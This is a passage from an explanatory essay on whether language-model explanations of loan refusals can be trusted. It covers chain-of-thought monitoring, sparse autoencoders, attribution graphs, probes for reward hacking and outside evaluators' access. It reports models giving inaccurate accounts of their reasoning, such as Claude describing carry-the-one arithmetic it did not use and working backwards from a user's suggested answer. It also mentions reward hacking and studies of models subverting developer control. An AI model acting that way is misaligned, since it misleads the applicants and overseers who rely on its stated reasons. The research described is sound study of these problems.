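This is a fair objection to the claim that models lie about their reasons, but it is a much weaker defense of an incomplete refusal letter. If the manager's email changed the decision and the letter mentions only debts, every sentence in the letter may be true, but the applicant can't contest the email's influence. American lenders must give the principal reasons for a refusal, and an incomplete account can easily leave one out.

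Baker and colleagues, whose work Young discusses, defend chains of thought on more practical grounds, arguing that they can help catch misbehaviour even if they don't mirror the model's computation. Gema and colleagues have some evidence on this. They asked language models to detect from a transcript whether the answer had followed the user's preference. Adding the chain of thought helped an older monitor, GPT-4o-mini, wherever the preference came from, but it detectably helped the newer GPT-5.6-Luna only when the preference was in the user's message. Chains of thought may be more useful for catching misbehaviour that requires planning, because if a model has to write out its plan in order to carry it out, a monitor can read the plan.

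Whether a model acknowledges an influence also seems to depend on the kind of influence. Young reports that Cornish and Rogers gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Its stated reasoning would therefore give readers a very uneven picture of the hints it had used.

### Sparse autoencoders

Mechanistic interpretability avoids relying on what the model writes. At each layer, a language model represents each token as a list of thousands of numbers. A single number in that list rarely has one meaning, since the same one may be high for legal language, Korean text and lists of ingredients. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that rewrites the list as a combination of a few items from a much longer dictionary:

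$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x+b_e),\qquad \hat{x}=W_d f+b_d$$

Here $x$ is the original list and $f$ says how active each dictionary item, called a feature, is. (These features are patterns inside the model, unlike the input features in a credit file.) ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and $\hat{x}$ is the attempt to rebuild $x$ from the features. The matrices $W_e$ and $W_d$ and the offsets $b_e$ and $b_d$ come from training, which in the basic version minimises

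$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i |f_i|$$

The first term rewards accurate rebuilding, and the second penalises using many features at once. Researchers then read the passages where a feature is most active and name it.

A name chosen this way is only a guess about what the feature does. If a feature is active on foreign surnames in loan files, the model might be using it to judge the applicant, or just to spell the name correctly in the memo. Researchers can find out by intervening, which means changing the feature while the model runs and seeing whether the recommendation changes. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Anthropic found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that was active on mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers forced it to ten times its normal maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. This is strong evidence that the feature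 influences output, but an extreme setting doesn't show how much the feature contributes in ordinary use. Switching the feature off in a real case is more informative about that.

The dictionary also loses information that the model uses. In 2024, OpenAI built one with 16 million features for GPT-4. When the researchers replaced the model's activity with the dictionary's reconstruction of it, GPT-4 performed like a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power.

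### Attribution graphs

A list of active features doesn't show how one led to another. An attribution graph tries to trace the path from the prompt to one output token. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which extends the method to models that also process images, describes a version that works roughly like this:

1. Train transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but imitate what a part of each layer does to its input, instead of rebuilding the activity at one point.
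2. Run the model on one prompt and freeze certain quantities, including the attention patterns, at the values they had. The rest of the calculation then becomes linear, so contributions add up exactly.
3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later feature and to the output.
4. Remove the negligible connections.
5. Have human experts work out the final circuit from what remains.

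The contribution of a feature $s$ to a later feature $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,(d_s)^{\top}J_{s\to t}\,e_t$$

where $a_s$ is how active $s$ is, $d_s$ is what it writes into the network, $e_t$ is the pattern that $t$ responds to, and $J_{s\to t}$ describes how the frozen network carries the signal between them.

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) applied attribution graphs to Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph suggested that it activated features for Texas before answering "Austin". The researchers confirmed this intermediate step by replacing the Texas features with features for California, after which the model answered "Sacramento".

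The same paper also compares the model's own account with its internals. Claude added 36 and 59 using one path that estimated the answer and another that worked out its last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school. In another case, a user asked for a calculation involving a cosine that Claude couldn't work out, and suggested that the answer was 4. Claude wrote down what looked like a calculation. The graph showed that it had worked backwards from the 4 to find an intermediate value that would lead there, which a reader could not have known from the written steps alone.

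These are selected successes. The researchers got a satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then the graph captured only part of the mechanism. In a companion paper on a smaller model, the version built from interpretable features chose the same next token as the original about half the time. Understanding the graph for a prompt of tens of words took a few hours. The bank's file has 2,000 words, and its memo would need a graph for every token. Because the method freezes the attention patterns, it also doesn't explain why the model attended to one part of the text and not another, which might be the main thing an applicant wants to know.

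### Google DeepMind's negative result and the return of simple probes

In March 2025 a Google DeepMind team published *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders On Downstream Tasks*. The team tested ways to detect harmful intent in users' messages, including kinds of message absent from the training data. A probe trained directly on the model's internal activity did this almost perfectly. Probes limited to a few autoencoder features did clearly worse, especially on the unfamiliar messages. The team made sparse autoencoders a lower research priority, though it still thought they could help researchers explore data.

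The result shows that a readable description can lose information present in the network, even about something as important as harmful intent, but it doesn't show that the named features are wrong. Surrogate models involve the same trade-off.

Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model gets credit for a task by cheating. Goodfire built probes that it says can detect this signal in real time and at scale, though it sells interpretability products and so has an interest in the finding. Even if the probes work as described, they only show whether one thing, chosen in advance, is happening. A bank could use a probe as an alarm, but it couldn't explain a decision to an applicant by saying that the alarm went off.

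Researchers can learn more when the training data are also public. In September 2026, the American research institute Ai2 described how Goodfire used Ai2's fully open training materials to trace unwanted behaviour to individual training examples and test targeted fixes. Customers of a closed model could not repeat this work.

### What outside evaluators get to see

A buyer who uses a model through an API normally has neither its weights nor its internal activity. Some developers also show customers only a summary of the chain of thought, which is itself the model's account of its reasoning. Outside evaluators have begun to get more access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examine their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought.

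In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that the company had started giving a METR team employee-like access. According to Dmytro Sizov's 2026 article for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories, including customer data and information about model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

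The redactions mattered in an early test of the arrangement, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which is about the speed of research rather than explanations. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. A committee of the British House of Commons asked for the full report. On 4 December White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, declined to provide it and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

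OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, describes narrower projects that OpenAI set up with four organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give details of two of them. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes OpenAI's terms for the other two in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

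| Assessor | Subject | Published details of the arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether reasoning about it would be detectable | Six people for four months |
| Goodfire | Model internals, to monitor and debug training runs | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some publication |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Samples of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records |
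| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Six weeks on site |

Depending on the project, assessors can see model checkpoints (saved versions from different stages of training), source code, training data and monitoring systems. This access is an advance. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes that, until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version, shortly before release. Apollo's project is also relevant to the reliability of written reasoning, because it examines whether the reasoning behind subversion would appear in writing at all.

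OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Mowshowitz welcomes the projects but argues they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

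Of the assessors, Goodfire does the work closest to mechanistic interpretability, and its independence is the most open to question. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'* reports that OpenAI considered buying the company, whose backers include Anthropic. Mowshowitz says Goodfire reportedly turned the offer down, but thinks its project looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI.

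None of these evaluators is meant to explain decisions about individuals. A bank may learn from their reports whether a model tends to deceive its developer, but not why the model recommended refusing a particular applicant.

### What a bank could put in the letter

When a bank refuses an application through a fully automated decision, European law entitles the applicant to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. A language model can produce a readable account for every applicant in seconds, but the bank has no good reason to assume that the account includes the factors that decided the case. An attribution graph is closer to what was actually applied, but producing one requires the model's weights and hours of expert work. The graph may not reveal anything useful, and it would mean very little to the applicant.

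The model's account can still be useful if the bank treats it as a set of claims to check. Some are claims about the file, such as a monthly salary of £2,400, which the lending manager or the applicant can check whether or not the account is faithful to the model's reasoning. Others are claims about what mattered, which the bank can test through an ordinary API. If the memo cites low income, the bank can raise the income throughout the file and rerun the model. If refusals fall from 45 runs out of 50 to 10, income clearly affects the recommendation, and the bank can say so. If they stay at 45, the bank shouldn't say in the letter that a higher income would have changed the result.

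This procedure tests only the reasons somebody thinks of. It would miss the effect of the manager's email about self-employed customers unless the bank also removed the email or changed the applicant's employment status. A bank should therefore test a fixed list of facts that ought not to affect the decision, as well as the reasons in the model's explanation.

Another option is to take the decision away from the language model. Young describes a method by Lyu and colleagues, called Faithful CoT, in which a model translates a question into computer code and a program runs the code to get the answer, so the steps from code to answer are faithful by construction. The method doesn't work for open-ended reasoning that can't be written as code, and it doesn't explain why the model chose that translation. But a loan decision fits this form fairly easily. The language model would read the file and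 fill in a table with the applicant's income, debts and missed payments, and an interpretable model would calculate the score from the table. The applicant could see the table, correct any entry the language model got wrong, and get an exact account of how the entries produced the decision.
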